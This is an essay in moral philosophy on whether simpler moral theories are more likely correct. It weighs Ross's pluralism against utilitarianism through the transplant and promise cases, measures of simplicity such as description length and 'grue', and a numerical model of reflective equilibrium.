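# Simplicity and moral intuition: whether a simpler moral theory is more likely to be right

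## The disagreement and its terms

Moral philosophers try to explain in general terms what makes some actions right and others wrong. Many think a theory with few basic principles and few exceptions is more likely to be correct than a theory with many. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, describes this project as more ambitious than codifying the moral judgments people already make, since a philosopher who pursues it will sometimes reject those judgments for the sake of the theory. Other philosophers think that morality is complicated and that a very short theory probably leaves something out. The two camps can agree about a great deal, but they disagree when a simple theory conflicts with a judgment that almost everyone holds firmly.

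### The transplant case

The usual example is a surgeon with five dying patients. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up and declines to give up his life for them. If the surgeon kills him anyway and distributes his organs, five people live and one dies. Kamm (2024) stipulates in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that the survival of the five is the greater good, and that each of them is equal to the healthy man in every morally relevant respect. Almost everyone who hears the case thinks the surgeon must not kill the man.

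If it is always right to do whatever produces the most good, then given the stipulations, the surgeon may kill the healthy man. So nobody can consistently accept both this principle and the common verdict. In practice, killing patients would surely not produce the most good, because people would stop going to hospitals. But one can suppose that nobody will ever find out, and the principle applies to that imagined case as much as to any real one.

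One response is to keep the principle and reject the verdict. People who take this view hold that the killing would be right and that our horror at it is a fact about human psychology. The other response is to keep the verdict and complicate the principle, for example by adding that one must not kill an innocent person to save others. Such an addition rarely stays that simple. Most people think that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people on the track and towards one, and a driver who does this also kills someone to save others. So the ban needs either an exception or a distinction between killing someone as a means and killing someone as a side effect, and that distinction will have its own hard cases. A philosopher who likes simple theories sees these changes as patching, while someone on the other side sees them as slow progress towards an accurate theory.

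### The terms

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right or wrong, and why. Its principles are general claims such as "breaking a promise is wrong" or "one ought to produce the most good". A principle is basic if nothing else in the theory explains it. Someone who thinks the only basic duty is to produce the most good would regard the duty to keep promises as real but derivative. On this view, promises matter because breaking them usually does harm, and they stop mattering when breaking them would do more good.

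Consequentialism is the view that only the goodness of outcomes ultimately determines what is right. The principle in the transplant case comes from act consequentialism, which judges each act separately by its outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known kind of consequentialism, measures outcomes by happiness or wellbeing. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, and the surgeon's killing is the standard example. Kamm, who uses the term "nonconsequentialists", points out that they can accept that consequences matter in some ways.

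Deontology need not be complicated, either. Zhao rates Kant's ethics, like utilitarianism, as very simple because it has one foundational principle, the categorical imperative (roughly, act only on a rule that you could will everyone to follow). The dispute about simplicity is therefore distinct from the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists. People confuse the two partly because utilitarianism is the usual example of a simple theory.

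Someone has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to them as they think about it, before any argument for it. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, uses an example from mathematics to distinguish how a claim seems from whether someone believes it. According to an axiom of early set theory, for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The axiom seems true to most people who consider it, including people who know that it leads to contradictions and is false. Similarly, the surgeon's act can seem wrong to a committed act consequentialist who believes it is right.

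A considered judgment, by contrast, is a belief, and it is more credible than most because the person making it is confident, informed, calm and has no personal stake. A disinterested reader's verdict on the surgeon would qualify, but a verdict from one of the five patients probably would not. People also make considered judgments about principles, for instance that a person's skin colour makes no difference to how much their suffering matters. A theory's fidelity is how closely it agrees with people's considered judgments.

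Philosophers also disagree about what a correct moral theory would be correct about. Zhao uses "moral realism" for the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense of "truth", whether they depend on minds or hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. Huemer reserves the phrase for the view that they hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, so that torturing puppies is wrong however anyone feels about it. Zhao's broader sense suits the question about simplicity better, because a theory can still get moral truths right or wrong even if they depend on what people value. An anti-realist might hold that "torturing puppies is wrong" expresses an attitude and describes no fact, in which case it is hard to say what simplicity could be evidence of.

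### Three questions in one

People who argue about simple moral theories are often arguing about three questions: whether simplicity is evidence of moral truth, how reliable intuitions are, and which should yield when a simple theory and a firm intuition conflict. Answering only one of the first two doesn't settle the third. Suppose two people agree that simplicity makes a moral theory more probable. One thinks the verdict on the surgeon is about as certain as a moral claim can be, while the other suspects that it comes from revulsion at knives and blood. They will probably disagree about the transplant case even though they agree about simplicity.

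According to Zhao, the choice depends on how far simplicity and explanatory depth favour truth, how strongly one expected morality to be complicated (or simple) before looking at the evidence, and how confident one is in the judgments one had before theorizing. Zhao draws on science, where a scientist may throw out an observation that conflicts with a good theory if the observation is more likely to be mistaken than the theory is. Such cases will arise unless mistaken observations are extremely rare, and Zhao argues that the same is true of moral judgments. This seems right, but it leaves open whether to throw out the transplant verdict. Firm and nearly universal judgments are the least likely to be stray errors, unless one has some specific reason to distrust them.

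Such reasons need not involve simplicity. Huemer wants philosophers to discount the kinds of intuition most prone to bias, and the case for doing so does not depend on how many principles they end up with. He discusses Peter Singer's well-known example. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes dry, but few think it seriously wrong to buy luxuries with money that could save children in distant countries. Singer suggests that physical distance explains the difference in people's reactions. If it does, and if distance is morally irrelevant, there is reason to distrust the more lenient judgment about buying luxuries.

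Nothing in that argument involves counting principles. Someone could accept it and go on believing in exactly as many basic duties as before, one of which has become much more demanding. Nor is the argument an attack on intuition as such, since, as Huemer observes, Singer relies on an intuition himself: that distance is irrelevant. (A sceptic could reply that the clash gives us reason to trust none of these intuitions, and that conclusion does not depend on simplicity either.)

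Conversely, systematizers, the philosophers who let simplicity and unity outweigh some considered judgments, need not distrust common sense in general. They might think that intuitions are mostly sound and offer no account of bias, yet still let a simple and otherwise successful theory overrule an occasional outlying intuition.

### Hume, Smith, Sidgwick and Ross

The complaint that moral philosophers care too much for simplicity goes back at least to the eighteenth century. Its most quoted version is in the second appendix to David Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume was criticizing philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes who traced every human motive to self-love. He argued that people certainly appear to have other motives, such as friendship, compassion and gratitude, and that we should accept this appearance until someone shows that these are self-love in disguise.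 He thought that all attempts to show this had failed, and he blamed them on a "love of simplicity" that he said had led to much bad reasoning in philosophy.

The remark is narrower than it looks when quoted alone. It concerns what moves people to act, and leaves open how many principles determine what they ought to do. Duncan (2008), in *Hume and a worry about simplicity*, also points out that Hume uses the remark to explain why his opponents went wrong, and relies on other arguments to show that they did. Hume did not object to simple theories in general. He praised the astronomy of Copernicus for its simplicity, and a few paragraphs after the remark he claimed that his own view, which treats benevolence as a separate motive, "has really more simplicity in it" than the selfish one.

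Qu (2023), in *Hume on Theoretical Simplicity*, explains how Hume could say both things. A theory can be simple in having few general causes, and its explanation of a particular case can be simple in being direct and obvious. Having very few general causes can make the explanations of particular cases tortuous. If self-interest is the only motive, then a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, and dies of grief when she loses it, must have been pursuing her own advantage, and the explanation of how she was doing so will be intricate. Qu compares act utilitarianism, which needs an elaborate account of justice because it has only one explanation of why acts are right. The comparison gives a reason to think that a theory can be too simple, whereas "love of simplicity" on its own is only an accusation about motives.

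Hume also thought that ethics and physics differ here. In physics, hypotheses that went against first appearances had often turned out to be right, but in the study of the passions he thought the obvious explanation was probably the true one. Anyone who wants to apply the scientist's preference for simple theories to ethics has to deal with that claim. However, Hume made it about human motives, and extending it to moral truth would take a further argument.

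Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), made a similar diagnosis of Epicurus, who had reduced all the virtues to prudence and all natural desires to bodily pleasure and pain. He attributed this to "the propensity to account for all appearances from as few principles as possible". Smith thought this propensity was natural to everyone, but that philosophers were especially fond of it because it lets them show off their ingenuity. He granted that people can often be talked out of bad behaviour by hearing how it will harm them, but thought Epicurus was wrong to treat this one reason for good conduct as the only one. Duncan finds the same worry in Francis Hutcheson, who used the phrase "love of simplicity" before Hume, and in Thomas Reid, and concludes that these writers wanted philosophers to be cautious in searching for simple explanations, not to give up the search.

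Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, took the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) quotes him as holding that the philosopher seeks "unity of principle, and consistency of method", even where this means revising common sense. He hoped to find a few primary intuitions of reason that philosophers could use to systematize and correct ordinary moral thought. He still relied on intuition, but gave the most authority to intuitions about very general principles.

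W. D. Ross, writing at Oxford a generation later, thought this kind of system-building distorted the facts. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued against Kant's exceptionless rules, and above all against G. E. Moore's view that the one duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought there are several basic duties, including keeping promises and making up for past wrongs, and that they can outweigh one another. He answered the objection that his list was unsystematic by saying that loyalty to the facts matters more than "a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity".

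Ross's favourite facts were about promises. Suppose that, all else being equal, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom one has promised nothing. If the only duty is to produce the most good, one should break the promise for the sake of a single unit, and Ross did not believe that anyone thinks this on reflection. The utilitarian's natural reply is that all else is never equal, because keeping promises strengthens general trust (a gain of *x* units, say) and breaking them weakens it (a loss of *y* units). The totals are then 1,000 + *x* for keeping the promise and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it, so keeping it may well produce more good.

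Ross responded by increasing the benefit to B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as one likes. After the loss of trust, breaking the promise yields 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than keeping it yields. So the utilitarian must again say that one should break the promise for a trivial gain. Whatever side effects someone adds to rescue the simple principle, one can adjust the numbers to restore the conflict, just as one can adjust the transplant case by supposing that nobody finds out.

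The argument shows that the simple principle conflicts with what people think about promises, but not whether people are right. The "facts" to which Ross wanted theories to be loyal were moral convictions. The chapter that contains the remark, *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), ends by comparing the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people with the sense-perceptions on which natural science rests. Ross accepted that some convictions are illusions, but he thought one should reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. A philosopher who thinks such convictions are frequently wrong will not accept that disagreeing with them means being disloyal to the facts.

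Ross answered that ethics has nothing to consult except reflection, and that the claim that one ought only to produce the most good has to pass the same test as everything else. He had tried sincerely to stop believing that promises bind in their own right, and could not. The simple principle did not strike him as self-evident. On this view, the promise case is a conflict between a general conviction and a more specific one, and the general one gets no extra authority from being simple.

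Ross also thought that common morality could be corrected. He allowed that research into the history of moral beliefs might expose some strongly felt repulsions as relics of forgotten totems and fetishes. Huemer could accept that reason for revision, and it too does not depend on simplicity. Ross would have welcomed a unified theory, writing that if further reflection discovered a perfect logical basis for his list of duties, "so much the better", but he saw no reason to expect one in advance. One act might be a duty because of a promise and another because of a past wrong, and if neither reason was found to reduce to the other, he did not think philosophers should assume that one must.

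## What makes a moral theory simple

A theory can be simple in one way and complicated in another. Hume thought this was true of the selfish theory of human motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* gives an example from astronomy. Galileo preferred a system with only circular motions because he thought circles were simpler than ellipses. Kepler replied that his ellipses needed far fewer orbits and reduced all planetary motion to three laws.

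### Six measures and four theories

People who call a moral theory simple usually mean that it has few basic principles. They could instead count its basic values, meaning the things it treats as good or worthy of respect for their own sake. They could also count its exceptions and its adjustable weights, such as how much a broken promise counts against a saved life. In science, such adjustable parts are a well-known cause of bad predictions. Other measures are the number of kinds of thing the theory assumes exist, the length of its shortest full statement, and its explanatory depth. Zhao calls a theory deep if its basic principles are far enough from particular cases to help us understand those cases. He lists depth separately from simplicity, but people who praise a theory's elegance often have both in mind.

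These measures rank the following four theories differently. Hedonistic utilitarianism requires whatever act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Kant's humanity formula, one version of his categorical imperative, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if and only if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Ross's pluralism has seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people.

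The table's counts of one principle and its depth ratings come from Zhao. The other entries are rough, and defenders of each theory would dispute some of them.

| | Hedonistic utilitarianism | Kant's humanity formula | Scanlon's contractualism | Ross's pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic principles | One | One | One, covering only what people owe each other | Seven |
| Basic values | One: pleasure, with pain as its opposite | One: humanity | Many: whatever gives someone good reason to object | Four: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and pleasure in proportion to virtue |
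| Exceptions and weights | No exceptions; needs rates of exchange among pleasures and pains | None stated | No exceptions; needs a strength for each objection | Any duty can lose to another; judgment supplies the weights |
| Kinds of thing assumed | Pleasures and pains | Rational agents whose worth nobody may trade away | People, principles and reasons for rejecting them | Promises, past wrongs, favours and so on, each with its own moral force |
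| Length of full statement | A few words, plus an account of pleasure | A sentence, plus an account of "merely as a means" | A sentence, plus an account of "reasonably" | A list, plus whatever can be said about weighing |
| Explanatory depth | High | High | High | Low |

Ross's theory has the most principles, and the other three tie. Kant's formula needs the fewest weights, at least until two duties conflict. Utilitarianism assumes the fewest new kinds of thing, because psychologists already believe in pleasure and pain. Zhao rates Scanlon's theory as less simple than Kant's, though it looks as short, because it covers only part of morality and a complete theory would have to add something about the rest.

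Ross does better if one also counts the factual assumptions a theory needs to explain anything. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed measuring simplicity as (*F* − *A*)/*F*, where *F* is the number of facts a theory explains and *A* is the number of extra assumptions it needs to explain them. Suppose that Ross and a utilitarian can each explain ten common verdicts. The utilitarian needs four assumptions, for instance that breaking promises damages trust, and scores 0.6. Ross needs only one and scores 0.9. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is often unclear what a theory has to assume, and that some assumptions are much bigger than others. Still, the measure includes these assumptions, which a count of principles leaves out.

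A similar trade-off affects egoism, the theory Hume was attacking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* reports Elliott Sober's observation that egoism involves fewer types of ultimate desire than its rival, but more beliefs about causes. A defender of egoism has to suppose that the mother nursing her sick child believes, at some level, that the nursing will benefit her. Which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts desires or beliefs.

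The same entry distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns the kinds of thing it posits. Improving one often makes the other worse. Astronomers kept the laws of motion simple by positing an unseen planet, Neptune, which added to the contents of the solar system. De Melo argues in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice* that philosophers have no way to decide which should take priority, elegance or parsimony.

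### Kinds and instances

Someone can prefer theories that posit fewer kinds of thing without preferring theories that posit fewer things. The philosopher David Lewis thought a hypothesis was better for having fewer kinds, but in 1973 he wrote that he saw "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", meaning fewer things of each kind. Nolan (1997) argues in *Quantitative Parsimony* that the number of things matters too.

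Nolan's main example is the neutrino. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists found that energy seemed to disappear when certain atomic nuclei emitted electrons. Wolfgang Pauli and Enrico Fermi explained the loss by supposing that each emission also released one undetected particle. Seventeen million smaller particles sharing the missing energy would have explained the loss equally well. That hypothesis also posits only one new kind of thing, and it needs every particle, since removing one would leave a little energy unaccounted for. Nolan thinks Pauli and Fermi would still have dismissed it, and that they would have been right to do so.

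It is not obvious what to count in ethics. One could count obligations, but act utilitarianism implies an enormous number of them, because everyone is always obliged to do whatever would produce the most good, and it would be odd to object to the theory for that reason. Philosophers do appeal to the number of kinds. *Must we be perfect* (2021) argues against the category of supererogatory acts, good acts that go beyond duty, partly on the ground that simpler theories are preferable. If there are no such acts and people must always do the best they can, there is one fewer kind of act, but many more acts are wrong, since every failure to do the best is wrong. Someone who followed Lewis in counting only kinds would treat the first change as an improvement and ignore the second.

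The distinction bears more directly on basic duties, but it is harder to apply there. If promise-keeping and gratitude are different kinds of duty, then Ross has seven kinds, and Lewis's preference for fewer kinds counts against him. But it doesn't if "basic duty" is the kind, because Ross then has seven instances of one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that judgments of parsimony depend on how one divides the world into kinds.

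Nolan would apparently prefer fewer duties either way, but his argument concerns hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well and differ only in how many things they posit. In ethics, a parallel would be replacing the duty to keep promises with two duties, one for promises made before noon and one for promises made after. His principle explains why that complication is pointless. It helps much less in choosing between Ross and a utilitarian, who disagree about what people should do.

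### How to manipulate the count

Counting a theory's principles is not straightforward, because several principles can be joined into one. I could join Ross's seven duties with "and" to make a single principle (keep your promises, and make up for past wrongs, and so on), but nobody would think I had simplified his theory.

Utilitarianism would not count as a single principle even if we counted only principles that can't be divided into parts someone could accept separately. One could accept that pain matters without accepting that pleasure does, or care about human pleasure and ignore that of animals. Ross's list of duties also has no definite length. He remarked that justice, helping others and improving oneself all fall under a general duty to produce as much good as possible. Merging the three reduces his seven duties to five, apparently without changing the theory.

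Another response comes from Karl Popper, who identified a theory's simplicity with how easily evidence could refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Nelson Goodman's counterexample, which compares the claim that all maples are deciduous with the claim that all maples, and all sassafras trees in Eagleville, are deciduous. The longer claim is easier to refute, because a single evergreen sassafras in Eagleville would also refute it, but it is not simpler. Similarly, adding a prohibition to a moral theory gives it more ways to conflict with people's judgments but doesn't make it simpler.

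A different problem is that "maximize the good" is one principle however many things are good. A philosopher could count only pleasure as good, or count pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty, fairness and twenty other things, and add rules for trading them off.

We can even make the principle forbid the surgeon from killing his healthy patient by stipulating that, from the surgeon's own point of view, his committing a murder is a worse outcome than five deaths. Philosophers call this kind of rewriting "consequentializing". *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* discusses projects that promise to match moral theories verdict for verdict on which acts are right, and interprets them as cases of underdetermination, in which the verdicts don't settle which theory is correct.

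If a theory with many prohibitions can be rewritten as a theory with one principle and the same verdicts, the number of principles is a poor measure of simplicity. The rewriting moves the complexity into the account of what is good. A fair comparison therefore has to count values and principles together, and hedonistic utilitarianism is still relatively simple by that measure.

The principle "maximize pleasure" is less simple once its terms are spelled out. Pleasure could be one feeling that a hot bath and a finished proof have in common, or it could be any experience that someone wants to continue. The principle also leaves open how to compare one person's pleasure with another's, and how to weigh intensity against duration within one life. Suppose someone must choose between ten minutes of pain at intensity 6 and an hour at intensity 2. If badness is intensity times minutes, the hour is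 worse, by 120 to 60. If badness grows with the square of intensity, the ten minutes are worse, by 360 to 240.

A utilitarian could reply that these are questions for psychologists, and that a theory can refer to pleasure without describing it, as a physicist can refer to gold without listing its properties. That seems fair about what pleasure is, but less fair about the exchange rates, because someone who knew everything about how two pains felt might still have to decide how to weigh intensity against time. Ross's duties need weights too, and probably more of them, so utilitarianism may well remain the simpler theory, though the difference is smaller than comparing two words with a list of seven duties suggests.

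### Description length

These examples suggest measuring a theory's full statement, including its list of goods and their exchange rates. Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea, called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which has a very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its own length, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than a list of the tosses.

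To apply this to ethics, one could describe a great many possible acts in a fixed order and write 1 for each permissible act and 0 for each wrong one. A moral theory would then be like a program that reads the descriptions and prints the verdicts. For theories that fit only roughly, Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes a two-part measure, *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*). *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the length of the data when one encodes them with the hypothesis's help, which increases with the number of errors that need correcting. If a one-principle theory took 200 bits and needed 900 bits of corrections, it would do worse than a pluralist theory that took 700 bits and needed 100. (Systematizers would object to treating people's verdicts as the data, since they think some of the verdicts are wrong.)

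Description length handles the attempts to make a theory look simpler than it is. Joining seven duties with "and" saves almost nothing, and a theory that refers to "the good" has to include the list of things that count as good. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. We can search for shorter programs, but we usually can't tell whether the latest is close to the shortest. Any statement of a moral theory therefore sets only an upper limit on its complexity, so a long statement doesn't show that the theory is complex, because someone may find a shorter one. Ross didn't claim that his seven duties had no briefer formulation, and he could not have ruled one out.

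Complexity also depends on the programming language. Suppose that *K*<sub>Java</sub>(*x*) is the length of the shortest Java program that prints the string *x*. One can turn it into a program in another language, LISP, by putting a translator in front of it. If the translator is *c* bits long, then

*K*<sub>LISP</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>Java</sub>(*x*) + *c*.

The same argument works in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant, however long *x* is. This is called the invariance theorem. It makes the choice of language unimportant for very long strings, since a constant of 10,000 bits hardly matters when a string's complexity is a billion bits.

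But moral theories are short. If one theory takes 300 bits in one language and another takes 500, a constant of 10,000 would allow the order to reverse in a different language. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a claim about the exact complexity of a single string is "not very meaningful". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives an extreme example, a language in which one's favourite hypothesis is "0" and all its rivals are extremely long. A follower of Ross could design such a language for the seven duties.

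Measuring simplicity by length also ignores how well a theory explains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that scientific theories aim to explain patterns as well as record them. The shortest program that printed the right moral verdicts might be too hard to read to help anyone understand why an act was wrong.

### Grue, and words that make a theory look simple

The problem also arises outside programming languages. Goodman asked his readers to imagine that every emerald observed so far has been green, and he invented the words "grue" and "bleen". Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future time *t*, or blue and first observed after *t*. The definition of "bleen" swaps the two colours.

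In English, "all emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds first observed before *t* are green and those first observed after *t* are blue". But someone who grew up with Goodman's words would express the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue". To express the first, they would have to say that emeralds first observed before *t* are grue and those first observed after *t* are bleen. Each side thinks the other's hypothesis includes an arbitrary change at *t*.

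One can do the same with moral words. Call an act "clest" if it produces the most good of the available acts that don't involve killing someone as a means. "Always do the clest act" is as short as "always do the best act", and it forbids the surgeon from killing the healthy man. Someone brought up with this word would find act consequentialism complicated, because they would have to state it with an exception, as "do the clest act, unless killing someone as a means would produce more good, in which case kill".

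The obvious reply is that some vocabularies are better than others. Green things resemble one another, whereas a green emerald found today and a blue one found after *t* needn't share a colour. "Clest" likewise seems like two ideas stuck together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that measuring simplicity requires some restriction on which properties count, but adds that stipulating a favoured language is not enough. We also need a reason to think that brevity in that language tracks something real.

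In ethics, it is hard to find a reason to privilege some words over others when judging a theory's simplicity. A utilitarian might argue that "pleasure" refers to a real psychological kind, while "promise" refers only to a human convention. Ross could answer that everyone can recognize a promise, while philosophers can't agree about what pleasure is. A Kantian would want "person" among the privileged words.

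If the right vocabulary for ethics is the one whose words pick out what matters morally, choosing it requires already knowing a good deal about which theory is correct. Simplicity is then no longer an independent reason to prefer a theory. Taking the vocabulary from psychology or physics would avoid this circularity, but we would need a reason to expect moral distinctions to match the distinctions used in those sciences.

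Some comparisons can still be made without an arbitrary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a cautious test, on which one theory is more parsimonious than another if it posits only some of the things the other posits, and nothing else. If we apply this test to basic duties, Ross's list is simpler than the same list with an eighth duty to honour one's ancestors. Hedonistic utilitarianism is arguably simpler than Ross's theory, because Ross also thought that people have a duty to produce pleasure, at least for others, and added several more duties. The test can't rank utilitarianism against Kant's theory, because neither theory's basic duty is part of the other's.

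## Reflective equilibrium and how much revision it allows

Philosophers who agreed on how to measure simplicity would still have to decide how much of it would justify giving up a firm moral judgment. Most of them decide case by case, using reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says that this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and that even more philosophers use it than endorse it.

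### The method step by step

Nelson Goodman first proposed the method for logic. According to Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, he wanted to know how anyone could justify a rule of inference. He answered that we justify rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept, and inferences by showing that they fit the rules. When a rule clashes with an inference, we give up whichever we are more willing to lose. John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that Rawls had already recommended essentially the same procedure in earlier work.

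In Rawls's version, a person starts by keeping only her considered moral judgments. In 1951 Rawls also excluded judgments reached by consciously applying a principle, but he later dropped that requirement, according to the seminar notes *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007). The requirement made sense because a utilitarian's approval of the surgeon's killing is not independent support for utilitarianism if he reached it by working out the consequences.

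Next, she looks for principles that yield the judgments she has kept and, ideally, explain them and extend to new cases. She then checks for conflicts. When she finds one, she changes either the principle or the judgment, and she repeats the process until no conflicts remain.

These instructions don't specify which side she should change. Rawls thought that even convictions as firm as the wrongness of racial discrimination were only "provisional fixed points". Philosophers disagree about how much weight her starting judgments should keep. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, so that she needs some reason to abandon one. Michael DePaul gives them no priority over judgments she forms later. He allows for something like a conversion, in which she reads Marx or Nietzsche and rejects most of what she used to believe.

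### Distance and rescue

Suppose a woman shares two common judgments about Peter Singer's example. She thinks that she must rescue a child drowning in a pond, but that she may spend money on a holiday even if it could have saved a child abroad. The principle "save a life whenever it requires little sacrifice" supports the first judgment but contradicts the second. The principle "the duty to save a life weakens with distance" fits both.

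She then thinks of a new case. A child is drowning on another continent, and she can see the child on a screen and drain the water by pressing a button. She is sure that she must press the button and that this duty is as strong as the one at the pond. So she amends her principle to make the duty weaker when the victim is far away and many other people could help. Her principle and her judgments agree again.

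This is a narrow reflective equilibrium. She has considered only her judgments and some principles that might fit them, and has made small repairs. Her principle is now more complicated, and it still permits her to go on holiday.

In a 1979 paper, Norman Daniels developed wide reflective equilibrium, the version Rawls also preferred. In this version, a person considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, besides her own moral judgments and principle. A background theory is about something other than the principle in question, such as psychology, personal identity or what morality is for. It can give her a reason to drop a judgment whether or not the judgment fits her principle.

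Suppose psychologists showed that people react strongly to victims they can see and weakly to victims they can't, regardless of who else could help. That finding alone would only explain why she judges the holiday leniently. But suppose she also believes, from thinking about discrimination, that the importance of someone's life can't depend on how vividly other people imagine it. Together, the finding and this belief give her a reason to distrust the lenient judgment. If she drops it, she no longer needs the exception and can return to the principle that she must save a life whenever doing so requires only a small sacrifice.

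Under the wide version, she might instead hold a theory on which strong duties to help arise only between people who live under the same laws and pay into the same institutions. This theory would support the lenient judgment about the holiday, but she would then have to explain why she must press the button.

Daniels required background theories to have some support of their own. If her only evidence that her leniency is a bias is its conflict with the principle about saving lives, calling it a bias adds nothing to the case for the principle. He thought moral principles needed a check like the one we use in science, where a law's connections to other theories help us distinguish it from a generalization that happens to fit the observations so far. DePaul replied that testing principles against enough cases might work just as well to expose those that fit only by accident. But more cases help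 only if her judgments about them are sound. If she reacts too weakly to every distant victim, adding cases with distant victims will not reveal the mistake.

### A formal model

These descriptions leave open how much agreement with her judgments a person should sacrifice for a simpler theory. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, put numbers on the trade-off. In their model, a position consists of a set of commitments (the judgments a person currently accepts) and a theory (a set of principles). They score each position between 0 and 1 on three measures and take a weighted sum:

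*Z* = 0.35*A* + 0.55*S* + 0.10*F*.

*A*, or "account", measures how well the theory and the commitments agree. It is defined as *A* = 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of questions at issue and *D* is the total mismatch. *D* increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, but by only 0.3 for each question that the theory answers and on which the person has no opinion.

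*S*, or systematicity, equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles. *F*, or faithfulness, equals 1 − (*D*₀/*N*)², where *D*₀ is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or now denies. She can add new commitments without lowering *F*.

The sentences in their examples are abstract, but the logic of one example fits the following moral views. Someone starts with five judgments:

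- One should keep a promise to a dead friend to tend her grave.
- The surgeon must not kill his healthy patient to save five others.
- A father should pull his daughter out of a pond.
- A doctor should leave a patient who needs her if she can save two strangers instead.
- People should give money to save distant strangers.

She has no opinion yet on two general principles. "Always do what saves the most lives" implies the last three judgments, contradicts the one about the surgeon and does not settle the one about the grave. "Always be loyal to people who have trusted you" implies the first three, contradicts the one about the doctor and does not settle the one about distant strangers. The two principles also contradict each other. Together with the five judgments, they make seven questions in all.

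The table shows some positions she could end up in. The first three use the principle about saving lives, so in all of them she has given up her judgment about the surgeon. The last two columns give the total score, first with the standard weights and then with weights of 0.65 for account, 0.25 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

| Position | *A* | *S* | *F* | *Z*, standard weights | *Z*, changed weights |
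|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives, plus a second principle about the grave | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9867 | 0.9929 |
| Saving lives, with the grave judgment kept but unexplained | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.9908 | 0.9847 |
| Saving lives, with the grave judgment dropped | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.9918 | 0.9918 |
| All five judgments kept as five principles | 1 | 0.673 | 1 | 0.8204 | 0.9184 |
| Only the judgment about the father kept | 1 | 1 | 0.673 | 0.9673 | 0.9673 |

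With the standard weights, she does best to drop the judgment about the grave, but with the changed weights she does best to keep it and give it its own principle. Both positions have perfect account, so the choice depends on the weights for systematicity (*α*<sub>S</sub>) and faithfulness (*α*<sub>F</sub>). Keeping the judgment and adding the principle lowers her score by (*α*<sub>S</sub> + *α*<sub>F</sub>)/49, while dropping the judgment lowers it by 4*α*<sub>F</sub>/49. Keeping it is therefore better only if systematicity has less than three times the weight of faithfulness.

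The judgment about the grave doesn't conflict with anything else she believes. She gives it up only because keeping it would require another principle. Philosophers usually discuss giving up intuitions that contradict a theory, as the transplant verdict contradicts act consequentialism, but here simplicity counts against a judgment that her other principles just don't cover.

In the model, she gets there in several steps, alternately choosing the best theory for her current commitments and the best commitments for her current theory. At first she adopts the principle about saving lives and the one about the grave. Her mismatch *D* is then 1.6: 1 for the surgeon and 0.3 for each general principle on which she had no opinion. Without the grave principle it would be 2.6. Because the formula squares the mismatch, that difference outweighs the benefit of having one principle fewer. She then brings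 her commitments into line with her theory, which removes the mismatch. After that, leaving one judgment unexplained carries only a very small penalty, so she drops the grave principle, and then the judgment.

An equally good position uses the principle about loyalty. Here she keeps her judgments about the surgeon and the grave, rejects the one about the doctor and drops the one about distant strangers. The two routes tie at the first step, and the computer program picks one at random. The same person, with the same judgments and weights, can therefore conclude either that the surgeon may kill his patient or that he must not.

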